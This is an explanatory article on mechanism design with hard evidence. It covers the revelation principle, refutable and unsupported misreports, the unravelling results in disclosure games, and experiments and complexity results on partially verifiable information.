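# Refutable misreports and hard evidence in mechanism design

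## Two ways in which evidence exposes a lie

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that deals with decisions that should depend on facts known to only some of the people involved. An insurer does not know whether a worker is really ill, and a judge does not know how much damage the defendant did. Those who do know often gain by misreporting. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this theory. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a popular account from the same year, lists ordinary examples: sellers exaggerate their costs to get a better price, and people who would benefit from a joint project understate the benefit to pay less towards it.

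Most of the theory assumes that people can say whatever they like. A smaller literature, which took shape in the 1980s, adds hard evidence, meaning a document, an object or a demonstration that someone can produce if and only if certain facts hold. Such evidence limits the lies a person can get away with, and so changes which decision rules can work.

### Rules, equilibrium and honest reports

Economists call the people with the information agents. Information that only one agent has is her type, and information that all the agents have but the decision-maker lacks is usually called the state. A misreport, or lie, is a false claim about one's own type or about the state. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the agents' messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the notion to Hurwicz, who in 1960 treated both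 markets and their alternatives as systems of communication in which a fixed rule determines the outcome. The agents choose their messages knowing what each will lead to, and the decision-maker cannot change the rule after hearing them. This power to bind oneself is called commitment.

Economists predict behaviour under a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium, which assigns a message to every type of every agent such that no one can expect to do better by switching messages while the others keep to theirs. The designer starts from an outcome function, which specifies the outcome the designer wants in each state. A mechanism implements that function if it has an equilibrium that yields the desired outcome in every state.

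There are infinitely many possible mechanisms (auctions, ballots, haggling over any number of rounds), so nobody could search through them all. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. If some mechanism implements an outcome function, then so does a direct mechanism, in which each agent just reports a type and honest reporting is an equilibrium. To prove this, take an equilibrium of the original mechanism and write m(t) for the message that type t sends in it. Now let the agents report types instead, and give whoever reports t′ the outcome that m(t′) produced in the original mechanism. If type t could gain by reporting t′, she could have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so m would not have been an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, and by the end of the decade several economists, including Myerson, had extended it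 to agents who are unsure of one another's types.

Impossibility results also follow from the revelation principle. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no direct mechanism that both would join willingly can make honesty an equilibrium and also have the object change hands exactly when the buyer values it more. By the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure can do it. In the example in *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, both values are spread evenly between zero and one, and the best attainable result is that they trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least a quarter.

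The proof assumes that type t could have sent m(t′). This is safe when messages are only words, but it can fail when they include documents. If m(t′) was a certificate that type t does not hold, she could not have sent it. A new rule that requires only the statement "I am t′" would then allow a lie that the old rule prevented.

The principle also has a limit unrelated to evidence. The direct mechanism reproduces one chosen equilibrium but may have others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, builds a reporting game in which each of two agents gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if exactly one of them lies. It is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but also for both to lie. Whitmeyer proves that the principle can hold in every environment only for a designer who judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. Less optimistic designers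 want full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to yield the desired outcome.

### What an agent can show

A decision-maker who has only words to go on can tell two types apart only if they want different things. An auctioneer, for example, can exploit the fact that a buyer who values a painting highly will pay more for it. But different types often want the same thing. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) point out in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that a lawyer wants a ruling for her client whatever the facts, and an entrepreneur wants funding whether or not the company deserves it. If every type of a single agent can send every message, and all types rank the outcomes alike, each will send whichever message brings the best outcome, so no type can end up better off than another. The same problem arises with two opposed parties. In *Implementation with partial provability*,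 Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) consider a personal injury trial in which the plaintiff always prefers more compensation and the defendant always prefers less. Without evidence, the game between them and its set of equilibria are the same whatever the damage was.

Evidence can distinguish two states because it makes some actions available in one and not in the other. Write E(s) for the set of things an agent can present when the truth is s. Presenting an item proves only that the truth is one of the states in which that item is available to her. To take an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a deed with her name on it proves that she has owned a house or has obtained a forgery. It follows that nobody can prove something false, and that an item that leaves the state s′ open must be available in s′, since presenting it would otherwise rule s′ out. A mere statement, such as "I own a house",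 is available in every state and so proves nothing by itself.

The agent chooses whether to present the item. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson 2002, final version 2007) illustrates this with a man who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. If he has the coin, he can show it to the court, but he can also hide it or throw it away, and the court cannot search every place where it might be. Bull and Watson therefore treat showing the coin as an inalienable action, which means that a designer can reward him for showing it or punish him for not showing it, but cannot show it for him. Papers in a bank safe that the authorities know about and may lawfully open are a less interesting case, because the authorities can take them without the agent's cooperation.

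The standard small example is a piano player, which Ben-Porath and Lipman took from earlier work by Lipman and Duane Seppi, who credited it to Mike Peters. An agent either can play the piano or cannot. If she can, E(plays) contains a sonata and random noise. If she cannot, E(does not play) contains only the noise. She can prove that she plays but not that she doesn't, because a pianist can also produce random noise. Ben-Porath and Lipman think negative claims are usually hard or impossible to prove. For example, a farmer with ten sacks of grain can show ten or fewer, but cannot prove that there are no more.

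Fining everyone who fails to produce a sonata gives pianists a strong reason to play, but, as Ben-Porath and Lipman note, it also punishes honest non-players. Suppose instead that the agent first says whether she can play, and the rule fines her only if she says yes and then fails to produce a sonata. An honest non-player then pays nothing, while one who claims she can play is fined. Anyone can make that claim, but once the agent has made it, her failure to play shows that she lied. The rule still does not fine a pianist who says she cannot play and bangs on the keys to match.

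### Refuted claims and unsupported claims

The boaster and the modest pianist are both lying, but evidence exposes their lies in opposite ways. Let s be the truth and s′ the claim. A person refutes the claim by presenting something outside E(s′), that is, something that could not exist if the claim were true. A person supports the claim by presenting everything that would be available if it were true, and a claim without this backing is unsupported. The pianist who denies her talent can refute her own claim by playing the sonata. The boaster has nothing that refutes her claim, but she lacks something she would have if it were true.

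An agent can refute the claim s′ exactly when E(s) is not a subset of E(s′), which is Ben-Porath and Lipman's definition. She is unable to support the claim exactly when E(s′) is not a subset of E(s). The two inclusions run in opposite directions, but they are easy to confuse because in everyday speech both kinds of liar "get caught by the evidence". Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, distinguish the two conditions and use both to check agents' claims.

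For a single agent this leaves four possibilities. If E(s) and E(s′) are equal, evidence cannot expose the lie. If E(s′) is strictly inside E(s), she can support the lie by withholding the evidence that would refute it. If E(s) is strictly inside E(s′), she has nothing that refutes the lie, but she cannot support it. If neither set contains the other, she has evidence that contradicts her claim and lacks evidence that the claim requires.

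The example of a job applicant illustrates both ways in which evidence exposes a lie. She may hold no papers (type a), a diploma only (type b), a diploma and a licence (type c) or a licence only (type d), and she can show the employer any subset of what she holds, including nothing. Each of the four types can pretend to be any of the other three, which makes twelve possible misreports.

| What she really holds | Claims a | Claims b | Claims c | Claims d |
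|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: no papers | (true) | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| b: diploma | can support | (true) | unsupported | unsupported and refutable |
| c: diploma and licence | can support | can support | (true) | can support |
| d: licence | can support | unsupported and refutable | unsupported | (true) |

The applicant lacks the papers to support seven of the twelve lies. She can support the other five, in which b or d passes for a, or c passes for any of the others. In all five she understates what she has, as the modest pianist does. An employer who insists on seeing the right papers will therefore never be fooled by an applicant who overstates her papers, but may well be fooled by one who hides some.

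No two of these types have equal sets. A fifth applicant, who holds a diploma because a friend sat the examinations for her, would have the same set as type b, so no evidence she holds could distinguish them.

A lie can escape refutation or have full support, but it can do both only if E(s) and E(s′) are equal. If nothing in E(s) refutes the claim, then E(s) lies inside E(s′), so if the sets differ, E(s′) contains something she does not have. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with several agents, if nobody can refute a false claim about the state and the evidence differs between the two states, at least one agent cannot support the claim.

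With several agents, each person has her own set of documents, and one agent's documents may refute another's lie. Suppose that type c leaves her licence at home and claims to hold only a diploma. She won't refute this claim herself, but a licensing board can if it keeps a register with her name in it. Banerjee and colleagues base a mechanism on sorting lies by who can refute them.

### Maximal evidence and normality

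The test of support assumes that an honest agent can pass it, meaning that she can present all her evidence at once. An agent's maximal evidence is one presentation that proves everything her available evidence can prove. For type c, it is the diploma and the licence together. Evidence satisfies normality, a term from Bull and Watson, if every type of every agent can present maximal evidence. Lipman and Seppi earlier called this the full reports condition, and Banerjee and colleagues speak of the tightest evidence.

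Bull and Watson's formal definition of normality requires each type t to have an item e(t) such that any type who can present e(t) can also present everything else that t can. Under normality, the employer therefore needs to check only one item. An applicant can support the claim to be type c if and only if she can produce e(c).

Freedom to show any combination of one's documents is sufficient for normality but not necessary. In an example from Bull and Watson, two documents both exist in one state and neither exists in the other. Showing either document proves as much as showing both, so normality holds even if there is time to show only one.

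A limit of one document does harm the job applicant, though. Type c can show either her diploma, which proves that she is b or c, or her licence, which proves that she is c or d. She holds both but cannot prove that she is c. Type b has no licence, so by the comparison of sets she still cannot support a claim to be c, but an employer who sees only a diploma cannot tell the two women apart. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but, with time for only one piece, cannot distinguish herself from a specialist.

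Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a way round this, which they credit to Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. The applicant first states her type, and a coin toss then decides which paper she must produce. If she claims to be type c, she receives one dollar for producing the requested paper and is fined ten if she fails. Type c is sure of her dollar. Type b has an even chance of winning one dollar or losing ten, an average loss of $4.50, so she will not claim to be c. However, Ben-Porath and colleagues find such large fines unnatural in many settings.

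Bull and Watson argue that normality is common in reality. That seems right for paper records, since handing over a second document takes little extra effort. Time-limited debates and short interviews are the likely exceptions. Most of the literature assumes normality, largely because Bull and Watson showed that it allows the evidence behind a claim to be fixed, whatever outcome the designer has in mind.

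### When does exposure deter?

Suppose the employer turns away applicants who don't support their claims and pays the rest according to the type they claim: 10 for a, 20 for b, 25 for c and 30 for d. The seven unsupported lies earn nothing, which is less than any honest applicant gets, so nobody tells them. Four of the five supported lies lead to a lower wage than the truth would. The exception is that a type c applicant, who has both papers, can raise her wage from 25 to 30 by withholding her diploma and claiming to be type d. The diploma would refute her claim, but she has no reason to show it. Her incentive to lie would disappear if the wage for c rose to 30, or if the university published the names of its graduates and someone there had a reason to send the employer the list.

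Rejection also does little to deter some applicants. If the honest wage for type a were zero, an applicant with no papers would lose nothing by claiming a diploma and failing to show it. Honesty would still be an equilibrium, because she could not gain by lying, but lying might be an equilibrium too.

Banerjee and colleagues explain why heavier penalties alone are not enough to deter lying. A fine deters a liar only if she can avoid it by telling the truth. Suppose that a claim about the state counts as supported only when every agent has presented the evidence that goes with it, and that one of the other agents is withholding evidence. Then the true claim is also unsupported, so the liar would pay the same fine for telling the truth and has no reason to change her report. For exposure to deter her, the designer has to make the truth a better choice for her than the lie, and that can depend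 on what evidence other agents, who have their own interests, decide to present.

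## When silence gives a lie away: disclosure models from 1981 and their tests

An employer who announces in advance what each claim will earn can set wages so that telling the truth earns the most. Many people who look at evidence make no such commitment. A used-car buyer, for example, reads whatever papers the owner produces, estimates the car's value and offers about that much. Economists model such encounters as disclosure games, in which an informed sender decides what evidence to show and a receiver then does whatever seems best to him. Without commitment, the receiver cannot threaten a fine in advance. But he can draw conclusions from what the sender has not shown him, and in 1981 two economists argued that these conclusions can be enough to bring out the whole truth.

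### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers who deal with him only once. He wanted to know what a law requiring sellers to disclose facts would add to a law against fraud. The sellers in his model therefore cannot lie, but they can say as little as they like. The owner of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing.

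Grossman's example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning loses nothing by printing the exact number.

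Suppose a car is worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, each with equal probability, and the owner has a certificate that proves its value. If no owner showed a certificate, buyers would offer the average, $2,500. The owners of the two best cars would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then offer only $1,500 for a car whose certificate wasn't shown, so the owner of the $2,000 car would show hers too. That leaves only the $1,000 car, whose owner gains nothing by hiding its value. Economists call this process, in which disclosure spreads from the best cars down, unravelling.

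Grossman proves the general case by contradiction. Suppose the sellers of two items of different quality made the same disclosure. Buyers could not tell the items apart, so they would pay less than the better one is worth. But its seller could have gotten the full price by disclosing the exact quality, so she would not have made the vaguer disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has data about a product, the buyer decides how many units to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. The salesman's report can be as vague as he likes but not false. He could always reveal all his data, so he reports something else only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. Because the buyer reasons correctly, his opinion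 is also right on average, so it is never too high either, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

Milgrom had to exclude one equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone. But a buyer who received precise data would have no reason to ignore them, so Milgrom requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, including unexpected ones. The buyer then adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing data are as bad as they could be.

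An owner who shows no certificate and hopes for the average price is in effect claiming that her car is average. If it were, she could show a certificate to prove it, so buyers can tell from the missing certificate that the claim is false. An owner also gains nothing by hiding a good certificate, because buyers offer more for a better car. The job applicant gained by hiding her diploma only because the employer had fixed a higher wage for people with fewer papers.

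### What unravelling needs

The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has evidence, showing it costs nothing, and the seller knows what buyers want. Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence and able to take in everything the seller could show them.

The simplest obstacle to unravelling is cost. If the car certificate costs $600, the owner of the $2,000 car keeps $1,400 after paying for it. As long as buyers pay $1,500 for a car without papers, she is better off staying silent, so unravelling stops. Some facts are also too complicated to convey. Grossman mentions a doctor who would need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers.

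Grossman thought that a warranty could sometimes replace such evidence. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. In Grossman's model, the seller can offer a warranty that covers the whole loss from a breakdown and charge the most a buyer would pay for a car with that protection. If the seller offers a weaker warranty instead, the buyer infers that the seller expects to earn more from it at the buyer's expense, and refuses. Every seller therefore offers the full warranty at the same price. The buyer never learns how good the car is, but doesn't need to, because the warranty covers any loss from a breakdown. The argument assumes that the buyer dislikes risk and that the buyer's driving does not affect the chance of a breakdown.

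It is easy to overlook that the seller knows what buyers want, because everyone prefers more apples to fewer. A company deciding whether to publish its political donations may not have this knowledge, since the same figure may please some customers and anger others. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) links non-disclosure to this kind of uncertainty about the audience. If the company cannot tell which figure its audience would like best, no type has a clear reason to disclose first.

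Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst he has seen. The buyer is still sceptical but no longer learns everything. Normality fails here because the salesman cannot present all his evidence at once.

However, evidence need only prove what the sender wants people to believe, not the exact truth. If the farmer with ten sacks of grain wants to look rich to a lender, he shows all ten, and the lender correctly concludes that there are no more, although the sacks alone do not prove it. If he wants to look poor to a tax collector, he shows none, and his ability to show sacks does not help the collector. Ben-Porath and Lipman point to a 1990 article by Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura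 as a model with this kind of evidence. Those three economists also extended disclosure to people who reveal information before playing a game against one another, such as firms that disclose their costs before competing. Whether a firm discloses then depends on what it wants its rivals to believe.

### When silence may be innocent

Milgrom saw that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping this assumption by making the amount of data random, but did not pursue the idea. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information such as forecasts of annual earnings. Publishing a forecast would change the firm's price but not its future earnings, so a manager who withholds one cannot be protecting the business. In Dye's model, unravelling fails because the manager may have no forecast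 and cannot prove that he has none, just as someone who can't play the piano cannot prove it.

A small example shows how much a sender can then hide. An item's value *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller has evidence of *v* with probability *q*. A seller with evidence can show it or stay silent, while a seller without it can only stay silent. Buyers pay a price *x* when they see nothing, so a seller with evidence shows it when *v* is above *x* and hides it when *v* is below.

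Buyers who see nothing have to allow for both honest and dishonest silence. With probability 1 − *q* the seller has no evidence, in which case the item is worth 1/2 on average. With probability *qx* she has evidence of a value below *x*, in which case it is worth *x*/2 on average. The price of silence must equal the average value over all silent sellers:

x = [(1 − q) · 1/2 + qx · x/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

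Multiplying out gives the quadratic equation

qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0,

and its only positive solution is

x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

Substituting this back into the denominator of the first equation shows that the total share of silent sellers is √(1 − q).

| Probability *q* that the seller has evidence | Price of silence *x* | Share of sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
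|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As *q* approaches 1, the price a silent seller receives falls to zero and full unravelling returns, but slowly. Even when 99 per cent of sellers have evidence, those with values in the lowest 9 per cent can still hide it.

Buyers break even on average because the price already allows for sellers who hide evidence. Sellers who have no evidence lose. At *q* = 0.9 they receive 0.24 for items worth 0.5 on average, the same price as a seller who hides proof that her item is worth 0.1. Buyers cannot help the honest sellers by being less suspicious, since a higher price for silence would tempt more sellers to hide evidence. Buyers should not assume the worst either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, one of several articles that build on Dye's idea, explains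 that silent sellers may have nothing to disclose, so those with bad news can pass as sellers without evidence.

The hider lies by claiming to have no evidence. The document in her drawer would refute this claim, but only she can produce it. Later economists studied what a decision-maker can achieve in such cases by announcing a rule in advance.

The same calculation applies to the burden of proof in a dispute. If neither side produces a document, silence counts more heavily against the side that was more likely to have had one. Hyun Song Shin developed this connection in 1994, in a model where the court does not know how well informed the parties are.

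### Opposed parties who can refute each other

Distrust of silence matters most when one person controls all the evidence. A second informed person with opposite interests can make that distrust unnecessary. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that several interested parties can reveal everything in equilibrium even if they can prove very little. Their examples include trials, lobbying, political debates and contests for control of a company, where each side's preferred outcome does not depend on the facts.

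Their rule "believe unless refuted" shows why so little proof is needed. Imagine a lawsuit in which the damage is between $1,000 and $100,000, in whole thousands, and both parties know the true figure. The plaintiff names a figure first. The defendant can then present one document and name a different figure. The judge believes the plaintiff unless the document refutes her figure, in which case he believes the defendant. Each document rules out only one figure, and the defendant has one for every figure except the true one.

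A document that rules out $60,000 leaves 99 other figures open, but it can deter the plaintiff from falsely claiming $60,000. If the true figure is $40,000 and she claims $60,000, the defendant will present the document and name $1,000, which is what she will get. If she claims $40,000, he cannot refute her, because no evidence can rule out the true figure. If she claims less, he will agree. Her best choice is therefore to tell the truth, and the judge learns the exact figure although nobody has proved it.

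The order of speaking matters in this example. The defendant learns from the plaintiff's claim which figure to rule out. If both had to submit their papers at the same time, he would have to guess. Under normality (Lipman and Seppi's full reports condition), he could present all 99 documents together and would not need to hear the plaintiff first.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked when a rule leads to the truth even if the decision-maker knows very little about what the speakers want or how they will behave. In the lawsuit, a judge who believes a claim unless it is refuted can reach the truth without knowing which party wants a higher figure, as long as he knows that they want opposite things. If the first speaker would gain from a lie, the second would lose from it and so has a reason to refute it. A buyer who reads silence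 as bad news needs to know much more, namely what the seller would have liked to prove.

The protection disappears if the parties want the same thing. A car owner and a garage that hopes to do the repairs may both prefer a high estimate of the damage, so neither will refute the other. Ben-Porath and Lipman also note that Lipman and Seppi gave all parties the same evidence and mostly let each speak only once, in turn. Assuming shared evidence is demanding, since in many disputes only the liar has the document that would refute the lie.

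### Laboratory tests

Grossman stressed that his buyers need no experience with the seller, because they can work out the meaning of silence by reasoning alone. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender and a receiver, and asked the players about their beliefs about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so those who withheld information were not misreading the game. However, many receivers thought too well of silent senders when they did not get repeated feedback.

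Receivers were less sceptical than the models assume, and a sender facing a trusting receiver does best to hide more. If car buyers kept offering $2,500 for a car without a certificate, the owners of the $1,000 and $2,000 cars would gain by hiding their certificates, and the buyers would overpay by $1,000 on average. Because receivers made this mistake without repeated feedback, it should matter most for rare purchases, which are the ones Grossman had in mind.

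Jeanne Hagenbach and Eduardo Perez-Richet published an experiment in 2018 that varied what senders wanted receivers to believe. Unravelling requires a type that nobody wants to be mistaken for, so that the receiver can attribute silence to that type. Suppose that type A wants to pass for B, B for C, and C for A. If the receiver attributes silence to A, C gains by saying nothing. If he attributes it to B, A gains, and if he attributes it to C, B gains. No interpretation of silence can therefore make all three disclose. Unravelling fails in such games because the types don't all agree on which belief is best.

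Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied senders who could not show all their evidence. They recruited 192 people at the University of Nottingham, who each played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver. Each round, the sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told the receiver, truthfully or not, what both cards were. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. The sender earned 50 pence whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver earned 50 pence for accepting a good hand (a total of at least 11) or rejecting a bad one. The sender chose which card to show in half of the sessions, and the receiver chose in the other half.

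Since no sender can show both cards, normality fails and unravelling does not apply, but one card is still informative. Suppose the sender always shows the higher card. If it is a 7, seven of the thirteen possible hands are good. If it is a 6, only three of eleven are good, so the receiver should accept when he sees a 7 or more. This rule is correct for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81 per cent. It wrongly accepts twelve bad hands, such as a 9 and a 1, and wrongly rejects three good ones, such as a pair of sixes.

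Earlier work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein implies that the receiver could not improve on this outcome by committing to a rule in advance, and that in theory he loses nothing by letting the sender choose the card. From 2017, other economists studied more generally when commitment makes no difference. But the game also has worse equilibria, so theory alone could not predict how people would play.

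| | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Good hands reported truthfully | 85% | 92% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully | 20% | 19% |
| Bad hands accepted, higher card 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hands accepted, higher card below 7 | 14% | 23% |
| Correct decisions by receivers | 77% | 78% |

The difference between 77 and 78 per cent was not statistically significant, so receivers did about equally well whoever chose the card. When senders could choose and described their hand as good, they showed the higher card 96 per cent of the time. With a bad hand that included a 7 or higher, they usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the one that would stay hidden, so the receiver could not refute the lie.

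When receivers chose which card to check and the sender claimed a good hand, they found a false claim about that card in 30 per cent of cases. They rejected 95 per cent of those hands, which was sensible because only about a tenth were good. But receivers checked the higher of two unequal claims only 65 per cent of the time, although it was more likely to be false. Given how senders behaved, a receiver could have made the right decision in 85 per cent of rounds by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true, the card was at least a 7 and the sender had described the hand as good.

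The sender's description of the hand helped even though the sender could lie without penalty. Some senders with bad hands admitted it, and more than 98 per cent of the hands that senders described as bad really were.

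## Green and Laffont, 1986: limits on which types an agent can claim to be

The receivers in the card experiment decided after seeing a card. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied a designer who announces a rule before agents report. When agents have no evidence, the revelation principle lets such a designer consider only rules that give agents no reason to lie. Green and Laffont asked when the principle still holds if each type can tell only some lies.

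Green and Laffont's model has a single agent, whose type θ determines both what she wants and the set M(θ) of types she can claim to be. This set always includes θ, so she can always tell the truth. The designer announces an outcome for every claim, and the agent picks the claim in M(θ) whose outcome she likes best. If every type can make every claim, this is the ordinary model without evidence.

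In Green and Laffont's model, an agent can tell some lies without expense or risk and cannot tell others at all. The model contains no documents, and Green and Laffont leave open what makes a lie impossible. The agent may lack a certificate, or an inspector may be certain to detect the lie. Bull and Watson, who call this an abstract-declaration model, later worked out when one can derive the set of claims available to each type from actual documents.

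### The nested range condition

Green and Laffont's answer is the nested range condition, which requires that M(θ′) be contained in M(θ) whenever θ′ is in M(θ). A type that can claim to be θ′ can then also claim to be any type that θ′ can claim to be. If the condition holds, any outcome function that some rule implements can also be implemented by a rule under which agents report honestly. If it fails, there are preferences and an outcome function that can be implemented only by rules that make some type lie.

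The condition ensures that if θ can report θ′, she could also have made whatever claim θ′ made under the old rule. The usual proof of the revelation principle assumes this. Since θ preferred her own claim under the old rule, she has nothing to gain from lying under the new one.

The proof fails if θ can pass for θ′ and θ′ can pass for θ″, but θ cannot pass for θ″. Under the old rule, θ′ may have claimed to be θ″ to get an outcome that θ could not reach. Under the honest rule, anyone who reports θ′ gets that outcome, so θ can now get it by claiming to be θ′.

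### A rule that works only because someone lies

Green and Laffont demonstrated the problem with three types, in an example that Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells. Type 1 can claim to be 1 or 2, type 2 can claim to be 2 or 3, and type 3 can only tell the truth:

M(1) = {1, 2}, M(2) = {2, 3}, M(3) = {3}.

There are two outcomes, Low and High, and every type prefers High. The designer wants Low for type 1 and High for types 2 and 3. The table compares the obvious honest rule with a stricter one.

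| True type | Outcome the designer wants | If claims 2 and 3 bring High | If only claim 3 brings High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | claims 2, gets High | cannot claim 3, gets Low |
| 2 | High | claims 2, gets High | claims 3, gets High |
| 3 | High | claims 3, gets High | claims 3, gets High |

The honest rule gives type 1 High when she should get Low. The stricter rule gives every type the right outcome, although type 2 lies by claiming to be type 3. No other rule does this, because type 1 gets Low only if claims 1 and 2 both lead to Low, and types 2 and 3 can then get High only by claiming to be type 3.

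The designer in effect requires a claim one step higher than the type he needs, because type 2 can exaggerate by one step but type 1 cannot exaggerate by two. He knows that a claim to be type 3 may come from type 2, so the lie does not mislead him, and he wants the same outcome for both types anyway. If he wanted to treat type 3 better than type 2, no rule would work, because type 2 can also make the only claim available to type 3.

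The same construction proves the second half of the theorem. Suppose θ can claim to be θ′ and θ′ can claim to be θ″, but θ cannot claim to be θ″. Suppose also that every type prefers High to Low, and that the rule gives High only to an agent who claims to be θ″. Type θ′ then gets High and θ gets Low. A rule that produced these outcomes with every type reporting truthfully would have to give High to any agent who claims to be θ′, so θ would make that claim and get High too.

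### How restrictive is the condition?

The nested range condition holds in many settings where people can lie in one direction only. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, mentions an online marketplace where someone can pretend to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier. A person who arrived at nine can claim to have arrived at ten, a person who arrived at ten can claim eleven, and the person who arrived at nine can also claim eleven, as the condition requires. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies another case, where agents can hide favourable evidence but cannot fabricate it. The condition also holds when people are limited by the documents they lack, provided they can show all the ones they have. Bull and Watson's normality is the counterpart of the condition for documents.

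The condition fails when small lies go undetected but a series of them adds up to a lie that would be detected. *Mechanism Design: from Partial to Probabilistic Verification* gives the example of a voter who can submit a ranking of the candidates that differs from her true one in a few positions, but would be caught if she submitted the exact opposite. A series of small changes turns any ranking into its opposite.

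Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, examined what the condition means in economic settings and concluded that it may be too restrictive. Strausz thinks it arises naturally in many practical cases, but agrees that Singh and Wittman found natural examples that violate it. In those settings, a designer who finds that no rule with truthful reporting works must also consider rules under which some agents misreport, because one of those may still work.

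### Searching for a dishonest rule

If all types rank the outcomes alike, the designer needs to check only one rule, which assigns to each claim the worst outcome he wants for any type able to make it. In the three-type example, claims 1 and 2 bring Low because type 1 can make both, and claim 3 brings High. If this rule fails, every other rule fails too, because making a claim's outcome better would give some type more than she should get, and making it worse cannot help a type who gets too little.

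The search becomes much harder if types want different things. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2008), in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any rule implements a given outcome function, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Checking for an honest rule is easier, because one only has to check whether any type would prefer the outcome meant for a type she can claim to be. With 1,000 types, that takes fewer than a million comparisons, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules even with only two outcomes.

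Auletta and colleagues start their proof from a standard hard problem in logic. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", one must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. They turn each list into a mechanism-design problem with two outcomes, yes and no, that has a solution exactly when such a choice exists.

Each variable x becomes a group of types that includes t, u, v and w. Types t and u both prefer no, but the designer wants yes for t and no for u. Since t can claim to be u, the claims t and u must both bring yes. The only other types that u can claim to be are v and w, so at least one of those claims has to bring no. If a yes for claim v stands for "x is true" and a yes for claim w stands for "x is false", then a rule that works never makes x both true and false. (Types v and w should get yes themselves, and they have further claims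 available for that purpose.)

Each clause becomes two types, c and d, who both prefer yes. The designer wants no for c and yes for d. Since c can claim to be d, the designer must answer no to anyone who claims to be d. But d can also claim to be one of the three types that stand for the parts of her clause, and she gets yes if at least one of those claims leads to yes. Finding a rule that works is therefore the same as finding values for the variables that make every clause true.

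The proof needs only one agent and at most three possible lies per type. Auletta and colleagues found a fast method for when each type has at most one lie, but left the case of two open. The problem's difficulty therefore depends more on the number of possible lies per type than on the number of outcomes.

A designer may also want the best rule rather than a way to implement a fixed outcome function. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is NP-hard where the revelation principle fails, even with two outcomes and types who all have the same preferences. The simple search above can test one outcome function for such types, but there may be far too many outcome functions to test one by one. The paper therefore looks only for the best rule under which every type reports truthfully. This is practical but can miss a better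 rule under which some types misreport.

### What payments add

Singh and Wittman also considered a designer who can pay the agent. In Strausz's version of the three-type example, Low is worth 10 to type 1 and High is worth 15. Suppose the designer uses the honest rule but also pays 6 to anyone who claims to be type 1. Type 1 now gets 16 by telling the truth and 15 by claiming to be type 2, so she tells the truth. Type 2 cannot collect the payment because she cannot claim to be type 1. The honest rule now works, though the stricter rule achieved the same outcomes without any payment.

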